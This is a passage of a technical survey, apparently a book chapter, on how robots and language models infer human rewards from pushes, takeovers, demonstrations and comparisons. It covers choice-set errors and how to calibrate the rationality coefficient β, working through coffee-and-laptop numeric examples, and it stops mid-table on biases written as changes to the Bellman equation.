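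Once a robot accepts several kinds of input, it can also learn from which kind a person chooses. Someone who hits the stop button instead of nudging the arm evidently thought a nudge wouldn't be enough. To combine inputs, the robot multiplies their likelihoods, each with its own β. As with the repeated detours, the robot will be overconfident if the inputs share a cause, for instance when a startled person pushes the arm and then shouts.

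### How a push changes the reward function

Engineers have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common approach, the arm yields like a spring and returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that the push is evidence that the plan was wrong. Their robot learns from it in the middle of the task:

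1. The robot plans the best trajectory for its current weights, τ_R, and starts to follow it.
2. The person pushes. The push lasts a moment and moves the arm at one point, so the robot has to guess the whole trajectory the person had in mind. It bends its plan: τ_H = τ_R + μA⁻¹U. Here U contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros everywhere else, μ sets how far the plan bends, and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push to neighbouring points.
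3. The robot assumes that the person wanted a better trajectory but disliked making large changes: P(τ_H | τ_R, w) ∝ exp(w·φ(τ_H) − λ‖τ_H − τ_R‖²). The number λ sets how much the person minds the effort.
4. To avoid summing over every possible trajectory, the robot approximates the sum near its own plan. The likelihood becomes exp(w·[φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R)] − λ‖τ_H − τ_R‖²).
5. The robot looks for the most probable weights, starting from a bell-shaped prior with variance α around its current weights w. It therefore maximises w′·[φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R)] − ‖w′ − w‖²/2α over new weights w′. The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update: w′ = w + α[φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R)].
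6. The robot plans a new trajectory with the new weights and carries on.

The update moves each weight in the direction in which the push changed that feature. Suppose a path loses 1 point per decimetre travelled, the laptop weight is 0, and the arm is following a straight path that will spend two seconds above the laptop. The person pushes sideways at the middle of the path. If A penalises differences between neighbouring points and the plan has five movable points, the push might shift them by 4, 8, 12, 8 and 4 centimetres, while the two ends stay where they are. Suppose the bent path spends only one second above the laptop. With α = 1 and the travel weight held fixed, the laptop weight falls to −1. The straight path now scores −10 and the detour still scores −11, so the arm keeps going straight. A second push with the same effect lowers the weight to −2 and the straight path's score to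 −12, so the arm takes the detour. It will also avoid a second laptop further along, even though nobody has pushed it away from that one.

To run this fast, the robot keeps only its best guess instead of the whole posterior, so it can't distinguish a weight based on one accidental bump from one based on twenty firm pushes.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the method on a seven-jointed arm that tilted its cup, carried it too high or carried it over a laptop. They pushed less hard and for less time than they did with impedance control, and the arm came closer to the target behaviour. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for impedance control, but they didn't find it any more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push the robot would sometimes "fall into another mode". The robot's problem was easy because Bajcsy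 and colleagues chose the target behaviour, showed it to the participants, and left the robot only one unknown weight per task.

A robot could also keep the bent trajectory without learning a reward. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues simulated this alternative on the coffee task in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021). The arm that updated its weights avoided the laptop on its own after four pushes, while the arm that only bent its path needed more pushes and more effort from the person because each push fixed only one stretch.

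A person who pushes a robot arm usually changes more than they intend. Pulling a cup down towards the table can also tilt it, and the original update treats the tilt as deliberate. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a restricted update, which changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. They simulated a person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body while lowering it. This person had to correct the robot at an average of 3.56 time steps with the restricted update, compared with 5.24 with the original.

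Twelve people tried both versions on a real arm, with mixed results. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, the restricted update learned weights closer to the target. When only the height was wrong, the restricted update was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height. Losey and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions in how long or how hard people pushed.

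Both updates treat successive pushes as independent, but people often make one correction to compensate for another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead infers the reward from the whole ordered series of corrections. In its example, a pair of robot arms must keep clear of the cabinets without squashing a bag.

### Takeovers, and the moments when nobody takes over

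In a takeover, the person seizes the controls, steers the robot out of trouble and hands control back. A robot that copies these episodes learns how to recover from trouble but not how to stay out of it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also use the stretches in which the person leaves the robot alone. Their algorithm, Expert Intervention Learning, draws three conclusions:

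- While the robot is in control and nobody steps in, its actions are good enough, though the person might have done something different.
- The last stretch before a takeover is bad.
- During a takeover, the person's action is better than any other action in the same situation.

The algorithm learns a cost for each action, as a weighted sum of features. The cost should be below a fixed threshold for actions that were good enough and above it for bad ones. During takeovers, it should be lowest for the actions the person took. If someone lets the arm cross half the table and grabs it just before it reaches the laptop, the robot learns that the first half was acceptable, that the approach to the laptop was not, and how to move away from the laptop. A method that learns only from what the person did during the takeover would miss the first two lessons.

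Spencer and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn from one human supervisor. The researchers labeled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad.

| Method | Human-controlled steps needed | Total steps needed | Jerkiness of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying full demonstrations | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Copying takeovers only | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
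| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| The human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

The car that copied full demonstrations never learned to avoid collisions reliably. The car that copied only the human's takeovers learned to do so fastest, but it weaved from side to side because most of its data showed someone swerving away from a wall. With Expert Intervention Learning, the car took longer to learn but drove almost as smoothly as the human. In simulation, this method needed the least data of all the methods.

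The simulations also varied how readily the supervisor stepped in. A strict supervisor had to do most of the driving and kept the car out of situations it could have learned from, while a lax one taught it almost nothing. The real supervisor was told to be as consistent as possible, which an ordinary user may not manage.

A person may let a robot continue without approving of what it is doing, either because they didn't see the danger coming or because they decided that stepping in was too much trouble. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) includes both reasons in its model of the person. It takes the value of what the person would do, then subtracts the value of what they expect the robot to do and a penalty for the effort of stepping in. The cumulative normal distribution converts the result into the probability that the person takes over. If a glass cup is heading for the edge of the table,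 the gap between the two values might be 2 points and the effort penalty 1, which gives an 84% chance of a takeover. If the cup is plastic and the gap is only half a point, the chance is 31%, so leaving the robot alone is weak evidence that it was doing well.

With this model, an arm that had to fit a block through a tight hole reached 80% success after four rounds of three trajectories each, while methods without such a model barely improved. In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier takeovers. The model assumes that people know what the robot is about to do, and the participants had watched the robot three times before they started. Takeovers by someone new to the robot would be harder to interpret. Takeovers can also train a robot that has no reward function. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile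 Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained robots from scratch while a person watched and stepped in.

### When the robot assumes the wrong options

Every likelihood in this section depends on a choice set, which the robot usually has to guess. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing the cheaper packet. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and high prices. Similarly, a person may carry the coffee close to the laptop because they haven't noticed the free space on the other side of the table.

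Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four small grid worlds, where a traveller had to reach a goal and avoid lava. The simulated people always picked the best option they had. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real choice set, so it is negative if the mistake helped.

| Best option | The robot's assumed choice set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
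| Open to the person | Too small | 0.04 |
| Open to the person | Too large | −0.04 |
| Open to the person | Partly overlaps the real one | −0.001 |
| Not open to the person | Too large | 0.228 |
| Not open to the person | Partly overlaps the real one | 2.059 |

Mistakes about which options the person had did little harm on average when the best option was both available to the person and in the robot's assumed set. The person then picks that option whether the true set is X or Y. If assuming X when the truth is Y makes the robot do worse, assuming Y when the truth is X makes it do better by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is exactly zero if both mistakes are equally likely, though a single robot with a single user may still do worse.

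The worst results came from cases where the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's assumed set. Suppose a person can choose only between two bad paths through the lava and takes the slightly better one. If the robot's set contains that path and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the path the person rejected, the robot infers that the person prefers lava and longer paths. One such trial had a regret of 24.7. Results this bad were rare, and the median regret was zero for every kind of mistake.

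A robot can at least detect when a person does something outside its assumed choice set. This shows that the set is wrong, and the robot can then fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues also suggest assuming a large set when in doubt, because a set that includes all of the person's real options will normally include something worse than what they chose.

### People who cannot show the better option

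Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. They consider people who control an assistive arm with a joystick, some of whom have physical disabilities. An expert can keep a cup of coffee upright, but a less skilled user who is trying hard not to spill any may do no better than spilling three quarters of it.

Suppose the robot is inferring whether the user wants to keep the coffee or pour it out. If they want to keep it, an upright cup scores 4, a tilted cup that loses three quarters of the coffee scores 1, and an overturned cup scores 0. If they want to pour it out, the scores are 0, 3 and 4. The robot starts with even odds, β is 1, and the user demonstrates the tilted cup.

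| Options the robot thinks the user had | Probability that they want to keep the coffee |
|---|---|
| Upright, tilted, overturned | 0.15 |
| Tilted, overturned | 0.73 |
| Tilted only | 0.50 |

A robot's assumptions about a user's abilities affect what it learns from a demonstration. When a user fails to keep a cup upright, a robot that assumes they could have done so learns to spill. If the robot knows the user's limits, it works out what they were trying to do and can then do it better than they did. If it underestimates the user so badly that it assumes they had no alternative, it learns nothing from the demonstration.

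Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if a person always picks their best available option, overestimating what the person can do can at worst make the robot certain of the wrong reward function, while underestimating it can at worst mean the robot learns nothing.

Jonnavittula and Losey's robot makes up alternatives to a user's demonstrations by adding noise to them or simplifying them, and assumes that the user could have managed those alternatives but nothing better. Waiting for users to reveal their limits would be unreliable, because people who are trying to show a task well avoid showing their worst. If a user can only tilt the cup or overturn it, and β is 5 on a scale where the two outcomes differ by one point, the chance of seeing at least one overturned cup in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. In simulations and a user study, the robot was better than the standard methods at inferring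 what people wanted.

This conflicts with Freedman and colleagues less than it seems to. The joystick user can't take the best option, and the robot's set of options is too large. In the grid worlds, that mismatch caused an average loss of 0.228, compared with 0.04 when the set was too small. A small set is therefore probably better for someone with limited control of the arm. A large set makes more sense if the person can do whatever they like and the robot's list of options is incomplete.

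The two papers' results on confidence also differ. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too large a choice set makes the robot overconfident, but Freedman and colleagues' robots tended to become underconfident. The proof assumes a perfectly reliable person, so extra options can only rule out more reward functions. If the robot allows for noise, extra options can raise or lower its confidence. After a demonstration of the wide route, a robot that considers only the middle and wide routes gives "the laptop matters" a probability of 0.73. Adding the near route raises this to 0.88, and then adding a second wide route lowers it to 0.83.

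### Doing a task and teaching it

A person teaching a robot may behave differently from one who just wants the coffee moved. With the laptop in the corner, a careful person who is only doing the task carries the coffee straight across, because nothing is in the way. If the same person is teaching, they may make an exaggerated detour around the corner, or move the laptop to the middle first, to show that the laptop matters.

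Suppose careful teachers make the exaggerated detour nine times in ten and hurried teachers make it one time in ten. A careful person who isn't teaching goes straight. If the robot mistakes this for a lesson, the missing detour lowers its estimate of the probability that the person is careful from 0.5 to 0.1. When the laptop is later in the middle of the table, the robot carries the coffee over the keyboard, which loses the careful person 7 points.

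The opposite mistake does less harm here. If a careful person makes the detour to teach the robot, but the robot thinks they are only doing the task, the detour looks equally pointless for both kinds of person, so the odds stay even. An undecided robot goes round a laptop in the middle, as it did with the hand-written reward. A hurried person loses 3 points from this and a careful person loses none. This result depends on the size of the penalty. If the careful person's penalty were 2 points per second instead of 5, the undecided robot would go straight over the laptop too, despite the lesson.

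Taking an instruction literally, as if the speaker had no particular listener in mind, can also be the worse mistake. For example, a robot arm told "Don't carry it over the laptop" could obey by never moving. Freedman and colleagues list misjudging how much someone is trying to teach as a known error in interpreting people, and cite a 2019 analysis of it by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan.

### Combining pushes with words

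A push specifies a movement precisely but leaves its purpose unclear, while a remark often gives the purpose but only a vague idea of the movement. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in one update. Suppose a push cuts the time the cup spends above the laptop by one second but also brings the arm one decimetre closer to the person's body. With α = 1, the update of Bajcsy and colleagues lowers the laptop weight by 1, as intended, but also lowers the weight on distance from the body by 1, so the arm will tend to crowd the person.

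If the person says "Keep away from the laptop" while pushing, QuickLAP passes the remark to a large language model, together with the change in features, the current weights and a description of the scene. The language model returns three things for each feature: whether the remark is about it, how far its weight should shift (m), and how confident the language model is in that shift. QuickLAP then applies Bayes' rule. A feature that the remark is about gets a wide prior, so its weight can move freely, and any other feature gets a narrow one. The suggested shift counts as a noisy measurement of the shift the person wants, with a small variance if confidence is high. Maximising the posterior for one feature gives

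change in weight = (Δφ + m/v) / (1/s + 1/v)

where Δφ is how much the push changed the feature, s is the variance of the prior and v is the variance of the suggested shift. For the laptop, take Δφ = −1, m = −2 and s = v = 1. The weight falls by 1.5, a compromise between the push and the remark. For distance from the body, the remark suggests nothing, so v is enormous and its terms vanish. With a narrow prior of s = 0.01, the weight falls by only 0.01. The robot has learned about the laptop and ignored the accident.

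Given a vaguer remark such as "Stay away!", the language model should mark several features as relevant, with smaller shifts and less confidence, so the push has more influence. In simulated driving and manipulation, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with using pushes alone or combining pushes and language by simple rules. Participants in two user studies found QuickLAP easier to understand and preferred the behaviour it learned.

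*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that earlier systems combining several kinds of input needed either advance information about the possible tasks or a round of reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. QuickLAP's update is a single formula, fast enough to use while the person is still holding the arm, but it relies on the language model to pick the right features. If the language model takes "Watch out!" to be about the laptop when the person meant their elbow, the narrow prior stops the robot from learning about the elbow, even if the person pushes the arm well away from it.

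## Deciding how much to trust the input

A robot needs a value for the rationality coefficient β before it can learn from anyone, and a bad value can turn one slip into a firm false belief. Suppose someone who cares about the laptop means to take the wide route, but their hand slips and the coffee goes along the near one. The near route's scores under the two reward functions differ by 2 points, so this demonstration divides the odds that the laptop matters by exp(2β), and a wide route would have multiplied them by the same amount. If the robot starts with even odds, its belief that the laptop matters becomes:

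| Assumed β | After the slip | After a wide route instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

At β = 5, the slip leaves the robot almost certain of the wrong conclusion. If it then asks the person to choose between the near and wide routes, and interprets the answers with β = 1, each correct answer multiplies the odds of the right conclusion by exp(2), so it takes five correct answers to bring the odds back to even.

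Many systems in effect set β to 1, or pick another value by hand, and use it for every kind of input. Ghosal and colleagues argue that each kind needs its own value, because giving a demonstration can be much harder than answering a comparison.

### Too high or too low

When there are only two candidate reward functions that mirror each other, as in the table, and β is the same for all the input, a wrong β changes the robot's confidence but not which candidate it favours. With other candidates, a wrong β can change which one it favours. In the maximum-entropy example, seven of the ten demonstrations took the wide route, two the middle and one the near. From these, the robot has to infer whether the laptop matters or the person doesn't care which route the arm takes, in which case all three routes score the same.

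| Assumed β | Odds after ten demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 to 1 that the laptop matters |
| 1 | 18 to 1 that the laptop matters |
| 5 | 8,800 to 1 that the person doesn't care |

At β = 5, someone who cared about the laptop would hardly ever take the middle or near route, so the three imperfect demonstrations outweigh the seven good ones.

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating β is the worse error:

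- If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes.
- The robot becomes more confident as the assumed β increases.
- If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β increases.

The argument relies mostly on the proposition about mistakes. If a person's choice scores g points less than their best option, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−βg). The slip onto the near route scored 2 points less, so its probability is at most 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 5.

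The proposition about a perfect person is too strong, because its proof leaves out the normalising sum Z. Suppose the person's true penalty is 2 points for each second above the laptop, and they go round a laptop in the middle of the table. The detour scores −11 and the straight path −12, so at β = 1 the detour has a probability of 0.73. With a penalty of 5 points, the straight path would score −18 and the detour would have a probability of 0.999, so the most likely reward function is not the true one, even though the person made no mistake.

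The same example shows that confidence does not always rise with β. If the robot starts out considering the two penalties equally likely, the detour raises the probability of the larger penalty to 0.58 at β = 1, but leaves it at 0.5 when β is 0 or infinite.

A person's best option always has at least an average share of the probability under their true reward. With three routes, for example, a correct choice has a probability of at least one third, however low the assumed β. The probability of a mistake can fall arbitrarily close to zero as the assumed β rises. A robot that assumes too low a β therefore loses a limited amount of evidence from each correct choice, while one that assumes too high a β can lose any amount from a single mistake.

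Guessing β too low mostly slows learning. At β = 0.1, the robot needs ten wide routes to become as sure as it would after one at β = 1, but it may still behave well in the meantime. After one wide route its belief is 0.55, which gives the wide route an average score of 1.1, the middle route 1 and the near route 0.9, so it goes wide. In simulation, Ghosal and colleagues likewise found that when the assumed β was too low, the inferred weights were less accurate but the robot's regret was about the same as with the correct β. They advise erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

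### Calibrating with a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a separate phase, before the robot tries to learn what the person wants:

1. Give the person a reward function that the robot also knows, for instance by telling them how many points each route is worth.
2. Ask for demonstrations, comparisons or stops that are good according to that reward.
3. For each kind of input, choose the β that makes the person's responses most probable. For a single choice c, this means maximising β R(c) − log Σ exp(β R(c′)), where the sum runs over the choice set. With several choices, add up these expressions first.
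4. Keep β at that value, and infer the unknown reward from new input.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the fit adjusts β until the modelled person earns the same average reward as the real one. If the ten demonstrations above came from someone who had been told the routes' scores, the fitted β would be about 1.06, the same as the weight the maximum-entropy algorithm found.

If a person answers nine out of ten comparisons between the near and wide routes correctly, the estimate of β is (log 9)/2, or about 1.1. If they answer all ten correctly, the estimate is infinite, because any finite β leaves some chance of a mistake. A short calibration with a careful person can therefore produce the most damaging overestimate, unless the engineer caps β or starts from a prior.

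Ghosal and colleagues tested the procedure on a 10-by-10 grid with tiles in four colours, where the reward depended on the colours a traveller stepped on. They fitted β from five responses to each of four known rewards, then inferred a new reward from five more, so calibration took four times as much input as the task itself. With simulated people who followed the noisily rational model, the fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average. When these people were very noisy, fitting β led to much lower regret than assuming β = 1, and almost as low as knowing the true value.

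Real people also make errors that follow a pattern. Explicit models of such biases are a subject of their own, but Ghosal and colleagues asked how far a fitted β could make up for not having one. They simulated three:

- Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards.
- People with an extremal bias judged a path mainly by its most intense moments.
- Optimistic people overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

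Fitting β reduced regret for demonstrations from people with the first two biases but did not help with optimism. When people were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a robot that knew the exact biases. On this scale, 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than moving at random.

A fitted β helps only if it carries over from the known reward to the unknown one. The best-fitting β was nearly the same across rewards for myopic people but varied for optimistic people. The coffee task suggests why. Someone who is sure the lid will hold takes the near route whether the robot's designer has told them to protect the laptop or to hurry. They look unreliable if told to protect the laptop and perfect if told to hurry, so a β fitted under either instruction is wrong for the other.

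A stable β isn't enough either. In the most myopic setting that Ghosal and colleagues examined in detail, one β fitted the behaviour well under every reward. The robot still couldn't find the right reward, because too many rewards explained the behaviour equally well.

Seven people, aged 21 to 58, then took part in a test of the method. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, and the robot inferred each reward with a β fitted on the other four. Demonstrating was deliberately difficult, because the game ran at six steps per second and the traveller kept sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

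Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference with comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the robot could choose between the two kinds of input (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they were not fully independent. The experimenters had also designed the interface to make demonstrations harder than comparisons.

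### Which kind of input to ask for

A demonstration from a perfectly reliable person should tell a robot more than a comparison, because the person picks from every possible trajectory instead of just two. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) points out that such a demonstration implies that the person prefers it to every alternative. If the person is noisy, the size of the choice set becomes a disadvantage.

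Suppose the person wants the cup put down at one of four places on the table, and the robot doesn't know which. The right place scores 2 and anywhere else scores 0. In a demonstration, the person can put the cup down at any of twenty places, sixteen of which the robot already knows nobody wants. In a comparison, the robot offers two of the four likely places. The robot needs two bits of information to identify the right place, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. On average, it gains:

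| β | One demonstration | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 | 0.27 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 5 | 2.0 bits | 0.5 bits |

When a very noisy person demonstrates where the cup goes, they usually put it in one of the sixteen useless places, and the robot learns nothing about the other four. Asking the person to compare two places avoids this, because the robot rules out the useless places in advance. But the robot may offer two wrong places, and then the person's answer is random. A reliable demonstrator doesn't have that problem, because they put the cup in the right place without the robot having to guess which places to ask about.

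Ghosal and colleagues found the same crossover in their grid, even when people were equally reliable in both kinds of input. This counts against the common practice in reward learning of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. For someone who struggles with the controls, the robot may do better asking for comparisons from the start.

A robot can make this choice itself by calculating how much information it expects from the answer to each question it could ask. That calculation also depends on β, and here a low guess is no longer safe. In one simulation, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, but the robot assumed 1 for all three. Most of the harm came from asking the wrong questions, because the robot underestimated how reliable the comparisons would be. In another simulation, the robot assumed 10 for all three, but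 the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The robot still mostly asked for demonstrations, the most reliable kind of input, so more of the harm came from trusting the answers too much.

Ghosal and colleagues note that these calculations leave out the time and mental effort each kind of input takes. Including them would probably favour comparisons even more when demonstrations are awkward to give.

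### Estimating β without a known reward

Calibration assumes that people can adopt a reward function on request. Ghosal and colleagues describe this as having to "incept" a reward function into someone's head, and say that how to obtain β in practice remains an open question. It is easy to follow a points scheme for coloured tiles, but harder to act as if a laptop were worth exactly three decimetres of detour. A person who misunderstands the instructions will look noisier than they are. Someone may also be more careful with their own laptop than with an imaginary one.

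Without calibration, the robot knows only the product of β and the scale of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that β cannot be identified without a calibration reward. Alternatives to calibration fix the scale in some other way or make an assumption about how people's errors are distributed.

A robot can estimate a person's reward and reliability together. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, simulated people steering a mobile robot through zones with different traffic rules. They fixed the reward's scale by requiring its weights to add up to 1, and the robot considered six possible levels of expertise for each person. After 20 demonstrations, joint inference came closer to the true weights than inference that assumed the wrong expertise. This was a lenient test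 because the assumed level always came from a different group, such as low expertise for an expert. For the noisiest people, the robot could infer that expertise was low but needed more demonstrations to determine the exact level.

When several people want the same thing, the robot can compare them with each other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each demonstrator a β and a personal deviation from a shared reward. The method adjusts the shared reward's weights to close the gaps between modelled and demonstrated feature totals, counting each person's gap in proportion to their β. If the model of a person earns more than the person does under that person's estimated reward, the method lowers their β.

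Across 121 simulated grid settings, this approach performed 30.3% better on average than standard maximum-entropy learning, which can do no better than the average demonstrator. In the video game *Space Invaders*, adding recordings of human players to those of a simulated expert raised the score from 768 to 910. A comparable method without a model of the demonstrators stayed at about 755. Beliaev and Pedarsani can't guarantee that they recover the true reward, since the data would fit just as well if the shared reward were zero and everyone had a private one. They discourage that solution by penalising large deviations from the shared reward. But a bias common to all the demonstrators doesn't show up as a deviation, so the method will include it in the shared reward.

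Agreement between people can serve the same purpose for comparisons. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating how often each person gives them. The method accounts for question difficulty, so someone who got the ambiguous questions doesn't look careless. Again, people who all make the same mistake will look reliable.

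In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) make β depend on facts about the person, such as age or education. β is a fixed function of those facts, which sets the scale, plus a learned weighted sum. It can be negative for people who tend to choose the worse option. The method improves the reward and β in turn, because the problem is well behaved in each separately but not in both together. In simulations that followed the model's own assumptions, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true values between 94.8% and 95.8% of the time.

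A simpler safeguard, also described in the 2023 survey, is to assume that a fixed share of answers is random. Suppose a person who cares about the laptop mistakenly prefers the near route to the wide one. At β = 5, the robot's belief that the laptop matters falls from 0.5 to 0.00005. If the robot assumes that one answer in ten is a coin toss, the belief falls only to 0.05, and a single correct answer brings it back to 0.5. The engineer still has to choose the share, but choosing it badly does less damage than choosing β badly.

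### Reliability that changes within a task

A person may guide the arm steadily across the open table and then fumble in the narrow gap between laptop and wall. With a single β, the robot treats both parts of the motion as equally reliable. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces β with a function β(s) of the state, so the probability of a trajectory becomes proportional to exp(Σ β(s) R(s)), summed over the states it passes through. Like the reward, β(s) is a weighted sum of features.

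This flexibility makes the problem of scale worse. Only the product β(s) R(s) enters the formula, so a robot that watches one person can't tell whether that person is clumsy near the laptop or doesn't mind being near it. Lerner addresses this by using data from several people who share a goal but are clumsy in different places. The evidence so far is slight. The method recovered the parameters that had generated the data in a small grid world, but Lerner did not run the planned experiments with human data.

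Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, provide better evidence that it is worth modelling how reliability varies by state, although they learn a policy instead of a reward. Their method estimates each demonstrator's skill in each state and imitates demonstrators where they are skilled. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot manipulation tasks, by 7% on average.

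Reliability can also change while the robot is working with someone. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) describes a robot that shares control of a system with a person, keeps updating its estimate of how that person is reasoning, and adjusts its help to match. The method uses ordered levels of reasoning in place of β and was tested in simulation. Merker and colleagues instead let β vary by feature to represent what the person was paying attention to.

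The most fine-grained approach gives every response its own β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people's comparisons of language model answers. One example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn to give high scores to answers that commit this fallacy.

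In their method, a second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. Because the judge looks at the chosen answer and not just the question, somebody who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps their full influence.

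Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke about 30 biases. They simulated the human labels, with three biased choices for every correct one, then trained a reward model on them and used it to train a language model. That model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. With a fixed β, or a random one for each question, the figure was about 1.7%. No fixed β could have helped much, because three biased labels outweigh one correct label at any positive value. With the values above, one correct label with a β of 0.95 outweighs three biased labels with a β of 0.05.

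| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, β = 1 | Correct answers, β set per response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On a second set of 205 questions, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for fixed values. It was 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions, this difference was not significant.

The results depend heavily on the judge. On the larger set, it identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time, after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it had the direction backwards. Compared with a fixed β, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. Since only a quarter of the simulated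 labels were correct, much of the useful information must have come from the judge.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) learns a reliability weight for each comparison from the data, without a judge. Because it has as many weights as comparisons, the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable. With three biased labels for every correct one, that assumption fails, and the correct labels would look like the errors.

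Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to decide which of people's stated preferences to discount risks paternalism. They defend it for biases that psychologists have long documented, where there is a correct answer to compare with. A robot learning how to carry coffee rarely has such an answer. If the language model classified a wide detour around a closed laptop as irrational, the robot would discount the demonstrations that show how much the owner wants coffee kept away from the laptop.

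## Allowing for false beliefs, short-sightedness and other systematic errors

A person who plans only two steps ahead makes the same mistake every time, whereas a slip of the hand sends the coffee the wrong way once. Suppose the arm can put the cup on a side table two steps away, which is worth 3 points to the person, or on their desk five steps away, which is worth 10. Someone who looks only two steps ahead never considers the desk, so they always choose the side table.

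Now suppose the robot assumes that the person considered both places, and is deciding between the true reward function and one that swaps the two values. At β = 1, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong one by exp(7), or about 1,100. Lowering β to 0.1 cuts that factor to about 2, but each demonstration still makes the robot more confident in the wrong reward function, and after ten the odds reach the same 1,100 to 1.

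A robot that knows how far ahead the person looks does not draw that conclusion. Both reward functions predict that the person will choose the side table, so they remain equally likely after any number of demonstrations. To learn how much the person values the desk, the robot has to see the person start within two steps of both places.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes they could stop. A model could predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

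### Biases as changes to one equation

Psychologists have described dozens of biases, some in formulas and many only in words. To compare their effects on reward inference, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, wrote eight kinds of imperfect planning as changes to the Bellman equation, which defines perfect planning:

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) is the most reward a person can expect to collect from state s onwards. Taking action a leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the sum runs over all next states. Each state brings an immediate reward r and then whatever the person can expect to collect from there, V(s′). The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The max picks the action with the highest total.

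V appears on both sides of the equation, so a planner solves it by repetition. It sets V to zero everywhere, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new V, and repeats until the values settle. Each round accounts for one more future step. The person with the side table can be modelled as a planner that stops after two rounds.

| Part of the equation | Bias | What changes |
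|---|---|---|
| max | Noisy choice | An average weighted towards the better actions replaces the maximum |
| P | Illusion of control | Each probability is raised to the power n, then rescaled |
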